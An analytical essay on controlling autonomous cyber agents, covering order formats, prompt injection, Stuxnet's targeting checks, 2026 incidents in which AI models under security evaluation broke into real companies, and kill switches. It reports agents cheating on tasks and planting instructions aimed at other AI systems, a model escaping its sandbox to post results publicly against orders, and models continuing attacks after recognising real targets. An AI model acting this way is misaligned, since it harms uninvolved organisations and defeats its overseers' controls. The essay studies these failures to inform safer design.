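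Clearer wording can help an agent that misunderstood a rule much more than one that understood the rule and broke it anyway. AISI's definition of cheating covers both actions outside the scope and actions that the rules explicitly forbade, so the overall results don't show how much cheating clearer wording could prevent.

These were also hacking tasks, where an ingenious solution can differ only slightly from a forbidden one. The rates may be quite different for an agent that books travel or writes reports. But hacking tasks are the relevant kind for a cyber weapon, because its commander wants it to find unexpected ways into some systems and stay out of others.

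### Orders from someone else

An agent can also follow an order perfectly but serve the wrong commander. In 2011, the Coreflood bots obeyed shutdown commands from the US authorities. According to Tyugu in the NATO CCD COE volume, the authorities needed a temporary restraining order for the operation, and they forced the botnet's servers to communicate with FBI software.

Coreflood is evidence that a simple command language does not make software safe to command. The shutdown command was unambiguous, and the bots' simplicity helped the authorities, because a program that obeys any command from the right server cannot detect a change of commander. An enemy could redirect a military agent with the same design just as easily.

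The usual protection against forged orders is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The agent ignores orders without a valid signature. This works well unless someone steals the key or the agent starts accepting orders from outside the control channel.

Language-model agents make the second problem much worse. The model receives its operator's instructions and everything else it reads as one text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the operator priority, but the model has no separate, protected input for orders. An outsider can therefore put instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the model may follow them. Security engineers call this prompt injection. The outsider doesn't need a key or access to the commander's server.

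At the dockyard, the intruder could leave a note in the planning office's files stating that the incident is over and the agent should restore the disconnected computers. The agent has to inspect those files to do its job. A cyber agent spends much of its time reading material that an enemy may have written or altered, whereas most office assistants mainly read text from colleagues and customers.

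In the July tests, agents tried this technique on other software. AISI reported that one agent attempted to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other automated AI systems might find and follow them. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduced, includes a fake message addressed to the next AI agent that might read it. According to the message, the malicious change had already been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. A false report like this can redirect an agent without containing an order, because it changes what the agent takes to be the obvious next step.

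An agent can follow instructions it comes across during a task instead of its orders, even when nobody intends to mislead it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

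OpenAI had confined the model to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its results. OpenAI said earlier models had failed to find such weaknesses and had given up on posting. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

Both instructions were clear, but the model gave priority to the wrong one. OpenAI did not explain the model's choice, but it found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, which suggests that the restriction to Slack may have had less effect as the work went on. The model may also have treated the contest's rules as part of the task it had to finish. This is a single incident with no count of comparable runs, so it shows that an explicit order can fail but not how often.

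OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better, added a monitor that reviews the whole run, and then restored limited access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for pausing and publishing the details. But he did not accept monitoring as a medium-term or long-term answer to models that circumvent instructions to complete a task, arguing that they will also get better at circumventing them. His objection is strongest when only the monitor enforces the order, and weaker when the monitor gives developers time to correct the training, which OpenAI said it was also doing.

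### What a fixed format gains and loses

Tyugu's advice would have had the watch officer send something more like this:

Hosts: PLAN-07, PLAN-12. Permitted actions: disconnect from network, copy memory. Expires: 16:00.

A host is any computer on the network. Let H be the set of hosts named in the order, A the set of permitted actions and t_end the expiry time. A separate program can then check every action a that the agent proposes on a host h at time t:

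allow(h, a, t) = yes if h ∈ H, a ∈ A and t < t_end; otherwise no

The program doesn't need the agent's reason for acting. If the agent can take ten kinds of action, the dockyard's 400 computers give 4,000 combinations of computer and action, and this order permits four of them. A tester can try all 4,000 before and after the expiry time. No comparable test exists for the order "Neutralise the threat on this network".

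| Failure | Order in ordinary language | Fixed-format order |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged or ambiguous message | The agent has to choose among many readings | The software rejects unknown hosts and actions, but the officer can still enter the wrong host |
| Unstated limits | The agent has to infer them from its training | The order forbids everything it doesn't list, but listed actions can have side effects |
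| Letter of the order | The agent can find many ways to make the threat seem to disappear | The agent has few actions to misuse, but no statement of purpose to guide it |
| Captured channel | Planted text may work as an order | Planted text can't widen the limits, but someone with a stolen signing key can |

The fixed format works as long as the situation stays as the officer described it. Suppose that at 14:20 the hostile program spreads to PLAN-31. The agent can detect this and could disconnect the computer at once, but PLAN-31 isn't in the order. If a new order takes 20 minutes, the intruder can keep copying files until it arrives. Howes and his co-authors complained of the same delay when human defenders had to wait for permission from their superiors.

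A fixed-format order can also permit too much. Suppose that at 14:30 another computer fails, and a technician moves the crane schedule to PLAN-12. The order still allows the agent to disconnect PLAN-12, which would now stop the cranes. An order to "stop the intruder without interrupting work on the docks" would have given the agent a reason to hold back. The expiry time limits how long an outdated permission lasts, but if orders expire sooner, officers must renew them more often.

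The officer could loosen the format by replacing the two names with "any computer in the planning office running the same program". This covers PLAN-31, but the agent must now decide what counts as the same program when the intruder has altered a few lines or a legitimate tool resembles it. The order is again easy to read, but the agent needs to understand the network well to obey it correctly.

A better compromise is to put the aim in ordinary language and the limits in a fixed format. The agent can use the aim to choose among permitted actions, and a separate program can block everything else. The agent may still misread the aim or follow planted text, but it can act only within the limits. At the dockyard, the officer might let the agent disconnect any planning-office computer except those that schedule the cranes, and require a new order for anything outside the office. For this to work,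 somebody must keep an up-to-date list of the crane computers.

The compromise fails if the agent can get past the separate program. OpenAI gave the model a clear instruction and ran it in a sandbox, but the model got past the sandbox. AISI used virtual machines to separate its agents from its other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out, but AISI put too few restrictions on what they could reach on the open internet. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

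AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. In August it concluded that good containment should not depend on whether a model tries to cross its boundaries. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most evaluation activity after tightening internet access, adding monitoring during runs and changing how it designs the tests.

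## How can an agent misjudge where it is and what it is attacking?

An agent that understands its orders can still attack the wrong computer. Situation awareness is the agent's picture of where it is, what surrounds it and what its actions have done. In 2013 Tyugu called this a key factor in the safety of cyber weapons. He had argued in 2012 that misunderstood situations are difficult to avoid because an agent works in an environment that is complex, or even unknown to its designers. He suggested allowing an agent to operate only on platforms it knows, a restriction that suits a defender much better than an attacker.

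### Why networks are hard to read

An agent can judge where it is only from names, addresses, files and the responses of other programs, and these may look the same in a hospital and a military headquarters. It can't see the beds, as a soldier who entered the hospital by mistake could. *A Methodology for Cyber Operations Targeting and Control of Collateral Damage* (Fanelli and Conti, 2012) gives the example of the same type of industrial controller serving a humanitarian purpose in one place and making munitions in another. It adds that military and civilian users may share a network, a cloud service or a single machine, and that new software can quickly turn a civilian computer into a military one.

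Shared infrastructure also spreads damage to people the attacker never considered. *Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire* (Greitzer, Clements and colleagues, 2009) describes a feud between underground gaming services in China. One side flooded DNSPod, a company that translates website names into network addresses, to cut players off from its rivals. DNSPod also served Baofeng, a very popular video service. Requests for Baofeng's videos failed and passed up to higher-level servers, which were overloaded too. The attack was aimed at a few gaming servers but affected millions of internet users in more than 20 provinces.

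The attackers could not have seen from the gaming servers what was happening to Baofeng. Agents have the same difficulty seeing the effects of much smaller actions. If a server stops responding, it may have crashed, blocked the agent or lost its own connection, and the agent cannot easily tell which. It is even harder for the agent to see the effects on people who depend on that server.

Defenders also set up decoys to mislead intruders, as the defensive agent Blue-17 did in the NATO group's scenario, and an agent that captures a decoy may report success. An enemy can also falsify what a machine senses. Tyugu's possible example was the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American surveillance drone that reportedly came down in Iran in December 2011. If Iran had captured it, he wrote, the cause was obviously an attack on its command and control system, possibly one that supplied false GPS positions. A drone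 with a false position could follow its orders and still land in the wrong country. But Tyugu was repeating other people's argument about GPS, and "obviously" is too strong, because a malfunction could also have brought the drone down where Iran could recover it. The case shows how such an attack could work, but it isn't good evidence that one took place.

### Stuxnet as a control problem

Stuxnet's developers had to solve most of these problems in advance. Fanelli and Conti accepted the common view that a state built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, although they noted that its origin and purpose remained uncertain. It was meant to damage centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning at very high speed. The centrifuges were probably on a closed network with no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to reach them on its own.

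Stuxnet first infected five Iranian networks, probably when someone plugged in a portable storage device. From there it copied itself to a wide range of Windows computers. Its developers made it spread broadly because they could not know which of these computers would eventually carry it to the centrifuges.

Stuxnet's developers were much stricter about when it could do damage. On each computer, Stuxnet looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to manage industrial controllers, then checked for a particular type of controller with a particular communications module. That controller had to be running at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, made by one of two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. The converters had to operate between 807 and 1,210 hertz for 12.8 days before Stuxnet interfered, driving the attached machines to very high speeds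 and suddenly slowing them almost to a stop.

Stuxnet also altered the readings sent back to the plant's management systems, apparently to hide the sabotage. In Tyugu's control loop, this attacks the link between effects and situation information. The plant's engineers could give correct instructions and still not find out what their machines were doing.

The developers had less control over where Stuxnet went, and it spread across Iran and into other countries. Fanelli and Conti found that on computers without the Siemens software, it appeared to do little except try to spread further. On computers with that software, it also altered some of the software's components, even if the factory had nothing to do with uranium. In their analysis, the extra infections did no physical damage, and the effects were temporary because the owners could restore their systems without replacing equipment.

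The extra copies of Stuxnet still did harm, because the owners of the infected systems had to find and remove a program that had changed their control software without permission. Each copy also gave someone another chance to discover the weapon and study it. In Tyugu's invented scenario for 2030, attackers have adapted Stuxnet for use against many other industrial systems.

Some controls limited Stuxnet's spread. It deleted itself from a storage device after three copies, and it stopped spreading after a fixed date. It also tried to contact a server whenever it started on a new computer, which gave its operators a chance to track, modify or disable it. But a closed network would normally block that message, so the operators probably had least control where Stuxnet was supposed to act. There they had to rely on the checks they had written beforehand.

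### Constraining the effects in advance

Fanelli and Conti used Stuxnet to argue that planners could direct the effects of a cyber attack at legitimate targets and greatly reduce the harm to everyone else. They were disputing a common view that computer networks are too complex and interconnected for anyone to constrain an attack's effects, and that all such attacks are therefore illegal.

Their method starts with a table of likely effects. Primary effects can directly damage physical things or hurt people. Secondary effects disrupt computer systems that physical things depend on, such as a railway's control network. Indirect effects change only information, and affect the physical world through people who act on that information. The planner also records whether each effect is permanent, temporary (someone has to repair or restore something) or transient (it fades soon after the attack stops).

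Next, the planner describes where the target is, what it is and whose it is. The planner then has to turn this description into control features, which are specific values the weapon can check before it acts. Fanelli and Conti sorted these features into four groups, or "planes". The table below splits the last plane in two, because presets and live human control depend on very different things.

| Control | Examples | In Stuxnet | Does it assume behaviour fixed in advance? |
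|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Hardware model, serial number | Type of controller, number and make of converters | Yes |
| Logical | Network address, installed software | Siemens software, operating pattern | Yes |
| Cyber persona | User accounts, digital certificates | None | Yes |
| Supervisory: presets | Start and stop times, triggers, limits on copying | Three-copy limit, stop date | Yes |
| Supervisory: live control | A person starts, stops or redirects the weapon | Contact with a server | No, but it needs a working control channel |

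The last step is to compare the effects and controls with the law of armed conflict. The weapon must be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, and the expected harm to civilians must not outweigh the military advantage. Fanelli and Conti proposed that commanders should reject any collateral damage from a cyber weapon that they would reject from a bomb.

On this basis they judged that Stuxnet spread rather indiscriminately but caused damage selectively. They saw some risk to other enrichment plants but considered it acceptable. They concluded that Stuxnet appeared to be a lawful use of force within an armed conflict, but did not address whether anyone was entitled to start such a conflict.

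Stuxnet is good evidence that developers can make a weapon very selective about what it damages, but weaker evidence that this is possible in general, because it is one case with an unusually distinctive target. Few military systems run 33 converters at those speeds for days, and an army's office server may look exactly like a school's. Fanelli worked at US Cyber Command and Conti at the US Military Academy, and although they wrote in a personal capacity, neither was a disinterested judge of whether armed forces can use such weapons lawfully. They also worked from a detailed analysis of Stuxnet published after its discovery, whereas a commander has to fill in the tables before launch.

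The method works less well for an agent that composes its own plans. Stuxnet had one damaging routine, so its developers could put all their checks in front of it. A planning agent has no single damaging routine. It might guess a password, change a setting or publish a file, and any of these could do harm on the wrong machine. The table of effects is also less useful, because nobody can list the likely effects of a plan that doesn't exist yet.

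A separate program can still enforce a list of permitted addresses, as in the dockyard example. Such a program has more difficulty checking what a computer does, because on an enemy's network the agent itself usually collects that evidence.

### Rare targets and false matches

Even a very accurate check can be wrong most of the time if real targets are rare. Suppose an agent examines 10 million hosts, of which 10 are true targets. It recognises all 10, and it mistakes any other host for a target only once in 100,000. Then:

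false matches = (10,000,000 − 10) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 100

share of matches that are correct = 10 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 9 per cent

So about ten of every eleven computers the agent attacks are the wrong ones. A tester who tried it on 1,000 ordinary computers would probably see no mistakes. Most of the agent's attacks hit the wrong computer because it examines a million other computers for every target.

The commander could demand better recognition, but for nine out of ten matches to be correct, the agent could make only about one false match in the whole search, an error rate of roughly one in 9 million. Searching fewer computers is usually much easier. If the commander can confine the same agent to a network of 10,000 hosts that contains all 10 targets, it should make about 0.1 false matches, and 99 per cent of its matches will be correct.

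Stuxnet's developers could not confine it so tightly, so they combined several checks. In the example, adding a second check that wrongly passes one host in 1,000 would reduce the 100 false matches to 0.1 if the two checks' errors were independent, but often they aren't. A good decoy, or a second enrichment plant with the same equipment, would pass every check on the list.

### Tests that reached real organisations

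In the incidents of 2026, too, errors were rare but the number of runs was large. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traces the three break-ins by Claude models to six test runs, about one in every 23,500 that the company reviewed. Irregular, an Israeli firm that assesses the security of AI models for their developers, built the tests. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. These rates are per run, not per host, and don't measure how often the models would go astray elsewhere. But developers run thousands of simulations before each release, so even rare mistakes will happen.

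Meta and Google also had trouble with Irregular's tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly accessed and altered an unnamed company's systems. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

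The exercises were of a kind called capture the flag, like the hidden-string tasks in which AISI counted cheating. The developers' accounts differ a good deal in how much they reveal about what each model took its surroundings to be:

| Model | What it entered | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did as evidence accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | One company's systems, including a database | At first a simulation; later, in all four runs, a real system | Continued; in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise |
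| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A security company's systems, after its code had run on 15 real computers | It considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Continued, and never reconsidered |
| An internal Anthropic research model, one run | One company's web application | A simulation for most of the run, then a real system | Stopped |
| Gemini, three incidents | Three companies' systems | Part of the test, according to Google | Stopped, according to Google |
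| Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems | Meta's statement does not cover this | Meta's statement does not cover this |

The only evidence about Muse Spark comes from Irregular, which wrote that various models mistook a real website for part of the challenge. Irregular also said the Meta and Anthropic cases involved the same fault in the test environment.

#### The wrong company with the right name

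The simplest mistake arose because the company that Irregular's engineers had invented as a target shared its name with a real website. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real site on the internet and attacked that. It took log-in details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Gemini did something similar in one of its three incidents, by guessing a password. In the other two, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it used log-in details for real companies that it had found in public collections of files.

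Irregular wrote that the models' instructions for this test included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Anthropic wrote that its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Both can be true, because telling an agent where its target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. In Fanelli and Conti's terms, the real company matched the target's persona but not its logical features. Separate software that blocked every address outside the simulation would have prevented the attack, whether or not the model mistook the company for its target.

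No such barrier was in place, and people seem to have misjudged the situation before the models did. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, about three months after the earliest incident.

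#### Evidence that a model explained away

Mythos 5 had better information but still misjudged where it was. To complete its challenge, it decided to publish a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python software. Early in the run it wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

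The date was correct, but a language model learns from text collected before its release, so it can mistake the present for an error. An agent on a long mission would have the same trouble with anything that had changed since its training, such as a new government or a company that had moved to a different network.

The package stayed online for about an hour. When automated security scanners began installing it, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise. Once it had concluded that nothing was real, it could interpret new evidence to fit that conclusion.

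Anthropic considered the models' belief arguably reasonable. They had been told explicitly that there was no internet access, and good simulations contain realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence of a real one. But Anthropic also criticised how far Mythos 5 went. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, and it tried to obtain money to pay for the number. A human participant would probably have realised by then that the exercise had gone wrong.

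In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Google also rejected misalignment as an explanation, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. This account of the incidents fits the research model and, if Google's description is accurate, Gemini. It doesn't fit the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs, when the model had recognised that the system was real and any mistake it made was about what it was allowed to do.

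Anthropic has apparently changed its view. In a September follow-up, it counted four incidents, all in tests by the same partner, and said it had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new assessment contradicts the July explanation and finds that the models' reasoning was biased. If so, the models may have favoured the belief that let them finish the task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still treats the incidents mainly as a problem with one supplier's tests. That explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why some continued and others stopped.

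The three Claude models differed on this point, and only the newest stopped. It had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised a real one before it identified the computer as part of a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. Anthropic saw a possible sign of improvement, but warned that these were isolated incidents in different scenarios, not a controlled comparison. Gemini's restraint is harder to assess because the evidence for it is Google's own account.

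Agents that an armed force trains on simulated networks could become confused in the same way. An agent that has learned that targets are usually simulated may be slow to recognise a real one, and models that recognise tests could mistake a real target for a simulated one or the reverse.

### Friendly fire

Defenders can damage a network even when they know it well. Greitzer and colleagues define cyber friendly fire as deliberate action meant to protect systems or attack an enemy but which harms one's own side. They exclude insider sabotage and ordinary accidents, such as a mobile phone interfering with a wireless network.

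Some specialists also wanted to exclude defensive action from the definition of friendly fire. They argued that if a new paint hides aircraft from radar but makes some of them crash, that is a design flaw, not friendly fire. Greitzer and colleagues replied with the case of a pilot who releases flares to divert an enemy missile, only for another friendly aircraft to suck them into its engine. The pilot never meant to hurt anybody, but the damage came from an action taken in combat against an enemy. They also count it as friendly fire when a defender disables friendly computers while fighting an intruder. Their definition is more useful for software because disconnecting computers is one of a defensive agent's most common actions.

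Their most instructive example comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre where they worked. The laboratory's operations team could no longer keep up with incidents by hand, so it evaluated a tool that would respond automatically. When the tool detected malicious traffic from a computer, it was supposed to find the switch, the device that connected that computer and many others to the rest of the network, and turn off the computer's port.

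The tool usually worked, but occasionally the part of a switch that accepts instructions failed, and the tool could not turn off the port. It then moved up to the next switch, detected the same traffic arriving there, and turned off the port it came through, which carried the traffic of every computer on the switch below. In one instance the tool would have cut off an entire building because of a single machine.

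The tool correctly identified the traffic as malicious and the port it came through, but had no information about how many other people were using that port. Greitzer and colleagues accepted that cutting off a building might be right if the traffic were dangerous enough, but thought it would usually do more damage than the traffic. They expected more false alarms when nobody checks the response, but saw that checking every response would take an enormous number of people.

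This failure is fairly easy to fix. The team could give the tool a map of the network and a limit on how many computers it may disconnect at once, and have it call a person when the first switch doesn't respond. This would work only if the map stayed accurate and the person could be reached.

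## What happens when contact with an agent is lost?

The laboratory's tool ran on a network where someone could call a technician, but there is often nobody to call when an agent is inside an enemy's network or on a vehicle under fire. While contact is lost, no one can correct the agent if it has misread an order, warn it that a target has moved or tell it to stop.

A commander receives reports from the agent and sends it orders, and either link can fail while the other still works. Without reports, the commander can still send orders but has to guess what they will do. If only the orders fail to get through, the commander can see the agent making a mistake but has no way to prevent it.

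### Why contact fails

Jamming is the best-known cause of lost contact. An enemy transmits noise on the frequency the agent's radio uses, which makes the messages unreadable. Kott and colleagues expected jamming to cut off agents on army vehicles much of the time. On a wired network, an enemy can cut contact by flooding the commander's server with traffic or blocking its address.

Armed forces and industrial plants use air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, to protect important systems. An agent that gets into one, as Stuxnet probably did, loses contact with its operators on arrival. Someone may be able to carry messages in and out on a storage device, but an order to stop could then take weeks to reach the agent.

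Once defenders discover the agent, they can cut its control channel. They may instead leave the channel open, move the agent to a decoy network and study it. The commander then keeps receiving reports, but they describe the decoy.

The commander may also choose silence, because every message gives the defender a chance to notice the agent. An agent that reports every ten minutes sends 4,320 messages in 30 days, and a pattern that regular is fairly easy to look for. Planned silence is safer than the other kinds in one respect, because the commander can set in advance when contact should resume, and a missed check-in is then real evidence that something has gone wrong.

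When contact is lost, the agent can detect only that an expected message hasn't arrived, but the best response depends on the cause. If a cable has broken, the agent should probably wait. If the defender has found the agent, waiting gives the defender more time. If the missing message was an order to cease fire, the agent should already have stopped.

### Continue, freeze, withdraw or delete

Developers have to decide beforehand what the agent does when no messages arrive. The main choices carry different risks in attack and in defence:

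| Response | Risk in attack | Risk in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent may attack after a ceasefire, or after civilians have taken over the target computer | The agent may go on blocking friendly users because of a false alarm |
| Freeze | The program stays where the enemy can find and copy it | An intruder can work undisturbed |
| Withdraw | The agent takes more unsupervised steps, often through other people's computers | The agent abandons the computer that may need it most |
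| Delete itself | The mission ends and half-finished changes stay behind | An enemy who can cut the link can remove the defence |

When contact is lost, a commander would usually want an attacking agent to stop and a defending one to carry on. If an attack stops needlessly, the mission fails but the commander can often try again, whereas an attack that continues needlessly may hit a hospital or restart a war. A defensive agent works on computers whose owner has agreed to its presence, and sudden silence may well mean that an enemy attack has begun. But Blue-17 overwrote a friendly agent while its command node was silent, so a defensive agent that carries on should probably have fewer powers than before. For example, it could isolate a suspicious program on its own machine but leave other machines alone.

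Stopping isn't always safe either. Many civilian drones fly back to their starting point when they lose their radio link, but software has no equivalent. If an agent has changed four of the seven settings on a pumping station's controller, freezing or deleting itself leaves the station in a state that no engineer designed. Finishing the job or restoring the original settings could do less damage, but both require the agent to take further actions without supervision. Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent record how to reverse each change before making it, although some changes can't be reversed.

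### Tyugu's emergency measures

In his 2012 paper for NATO CCD COE, Tyugu suggested several measures for agents working in groups, where a commander has weaker control over each one. Developers might have to build in backdoors, which are hidden ways of taking control, and a means of forced destruction. In an emergency, commanders would need to send multicast messages, which go to many agents at once. Agents could instead destroy themselves if they received no command and control messages for some time. Tyugu did not say how long they should wait or work out any of these measures in detail.

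A multicast order to stop is quick and doesn't require a list of where every agent is, but it can't stop an agent that has lost contact. In the Coreflood operation, the shutdown commands likewise reached only bots that were still contacting the seized servers. The commands stopped the program without removing it, so the authorities had to repeat them whenever an infected computer restarted.

If agents delete themselves after a period without contact, this covers the ones that a multicast order misses. It also lets the commander recall agents by no longer sending messages, because every agent that follows the rule will then delete itself, including agents nobody can find. The drawback is that the whole force depends on the sender, so an enemy who destroys the commander's transmitter will also cause the agents to delete themselves.

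Backdoors and forced destruction are riskier, because an enemy who captures one agent can examine it and learn how to destroy or redirect the rest. Digitally signing the destruction order reduces this danger, because only the commander holds the signing key.

All of these measures are reliable only if the agent's planner can't interfere with them. The timer that triggers deletion, like the limits on targets, is safer in a separate program. On an enemy's computer, though, both programs may run with the same permissions, and nothing there reliably protects the timer from the planner.

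### How long should an agent wait?

A heartbeat is a regular message that confirms to an agent that its commander is still in contact. Ordinary networks lose some messages, so an agent that deleted itself after one missed heartbeat wouldn't last long. But the longer an agent waits before deleting itself, the more it can do without supervision.

Suppose the commander sends a heartbeat every 10 minutes, and the network loses 20 per cent of them, each independently of the others. A 30-day mission has 4,320 heartbeats. If n is the number of heartbeats, p is the chance of losing one, and the agent deletes itself after k misses in a row, then:

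expected false triggers ≈ n × (1 − p) × pᵏ

The factor (1 − p) is there because each new run of misses has to follow a heartbeat that arrived. Without it, the formula would count a run of six misses twice when the limit is five. For a limit of five:

4,320 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.1

The table shows the same calculation for other limits. It also assumes that the agent takes one action every five seconds.

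| Misses before deletion | Expected false triggers in 30 days | Time since last contact | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 30 minutes | 360 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 50 minutes | 600 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 70 minutes | 840 |
| 10 | 0.00035 | 100 minutes | 1,200 |

These counts include repeated triggers, as if the agent restarted after each one. A real agent would delete itself at the first trigger, so with a limit of five, about two agents in three would delete themselves by mistake within the month. With a limit of ten, only about one in 2,800 would. The risk of doubling the wait is what an agent might do in the 1,200 actions it could take before deleting itself.

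The commander could send heartbeats more often. With one a minute and a limit of ten missed in a row, the agent would act without contact for only 10 minutes, or 120 actions, and the expected number of false triggers would still be 0.0035. But the mission would need 43,200 messages instead of 4,320, which would make the agent easier to detect.

Another option is for the agent to freeze after three missed heartbeats, resume when one arrives, and delete itself only after ten misses. It would take at most about 360 actions without contact. It would freeze by mistake about 28 times in the month, for an average of 12.5 minutes each time. The total is roughly six hours, or less than 1 per cent of the mission. This is much better for an attacking agent than any single limit in the table. It suits a defensive agent less well, because an intruder might need only a few minutes while the agent is frozen.

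### Jammed and forged heartbeats

The calculation depends on each heartbeat being lost independently of the last. Jamming, broken cables and flooded servers violate this assumption, because whatever blocks one heartbeat will probably block the next.

The same average loss of 20 per cent could also come in blocks. A fifth of 30 days is 144 hours, which could be 24 outages of six hours each. Each outage would block 36 heartbeats in a row, so with a limit of ten misses, the expected number of triggers would rise from 0.00035 to 24. In practice, the agent would delete itself during the first outage. To survive all of them, it would need a limit of 37 misses, which would allow more than six hours and about 4,400 actions without contact.

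Even that limit is safe only if the outages are accidental, because an enemy who learns it can jam the connection for seven hours. A commander who tests the agent on an ordinary unreliable network may therefore get excellent results but learn very little about how it would behave on a battlefield. No waiting time solves this problem, so it matters a great deal what the agent does when contact is lost. If an attacking agent deletes itself, a jammer can end the attack but can't make the agent harm anybody else. Jamming a defensive agent that deletes itself, however, leaves the network it was protecting open to attack.

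An enemy can also send false heartbeats. Suppose the enemy has captured an agent and wants to keep it running for study. If the commander goes silent to recall the agent, the enemy could fool its timer with a simple "still here" message. The commander therefore has to authenticate each heartbeat, normally with a digital signature. The signed message also needs a changing number or timestamp, or the enemy could record a genuine heartbeat and send it again the next day.

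Authentication lets an agent check who sent a message, but not why an expected message failed to arrive. Signed heartbeats therefore prevent an enemy from faking contact to keep the agent running, but the enemy can still cut it off.

An expiry date works without any messages. The agent checks the computer's clock and stops when the date arrives, which is how Stuxnet stopped spreading. But someone has to choose the date before the mission, and a date late enough for the mission to succeed also leaves time for the agent to do harm. This happened with Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Welchia removed a harmful worm called Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's repair for the flaw that Blaster used, and was due to delete itself when the computer's clock reached 2004. Before then, it overloaded networks,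 including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, as it searched for more computers to repair.

### Programs that nobody could recall

The Morris worm, WannaCry and NotPetya were far simpler than a planning agent, and none chose its own goals, but the people who released them lost control of them. They also show how kill switches (any means of stopping a program at once) work in practice.

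#### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It deleted no files, and he apparently wanted it to spread quietly. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris realised that administrators could protect their computers by faking a "yes", so he programmed the worm to ignore that answer one time in seven.

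Robert Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would contact the same computers. A machine that received 70 visits would acquire about ten extra copies, and the copies slowed many machines until nobody could use them. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

Morris had no way to order the copies to stop. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it out. The message arrived too late to help much because the worm had clogged the networks carrying it. The worm also contained a routine apparently meant to signal a computer at Berkeley, but a programming error kept it from working, so Morris received no reports from the copies. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and distributed repairs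 over the next few days.

Morris expected restarts to limit the number of copies, because restarting a computer removed the worm. But people restarted these machines perhaps every week or two, and the worm disabled them within hours. His one-in-seven rule has an equivalent in military agents. A developer who worries that an enemy will fake a stop signal may make the agent ignore some stop signals, and then it will ignore some genuine ones too.

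#### WannaCry

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed, but many organisations hadn't installed the patch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

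The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, mainly to track the infections, and found that this had stopped the worm. Each new copy tried the address before doing anything else and shut down if it got a response. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows whether the group intended this check as a kill switch or as a way to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests to any address.

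WannaCry's kill switch didn't restore files that the worm had already encrypted. It also failed on networks where the worm couldn't reach the switch's web address, so an organisation that blocked outside connections as a precaution could let the worm keep spreading internally. Other people tried to knock the address offline to revive the worm, and versions without a working switch soon appeared. One of these stopped production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC in August 2018, more than a year after the original outbreak.

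WannaCry followed the opposite of Tyugu's rule. It stopped only if it made contact, so any network failure that blocked contact let it keep running. An agent that deletes itself after a period without contact would have been safer, because the same failure would have shut it down.

#### NotPetya

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used, and sent out NotPetya as an update. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to recover their data. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military.

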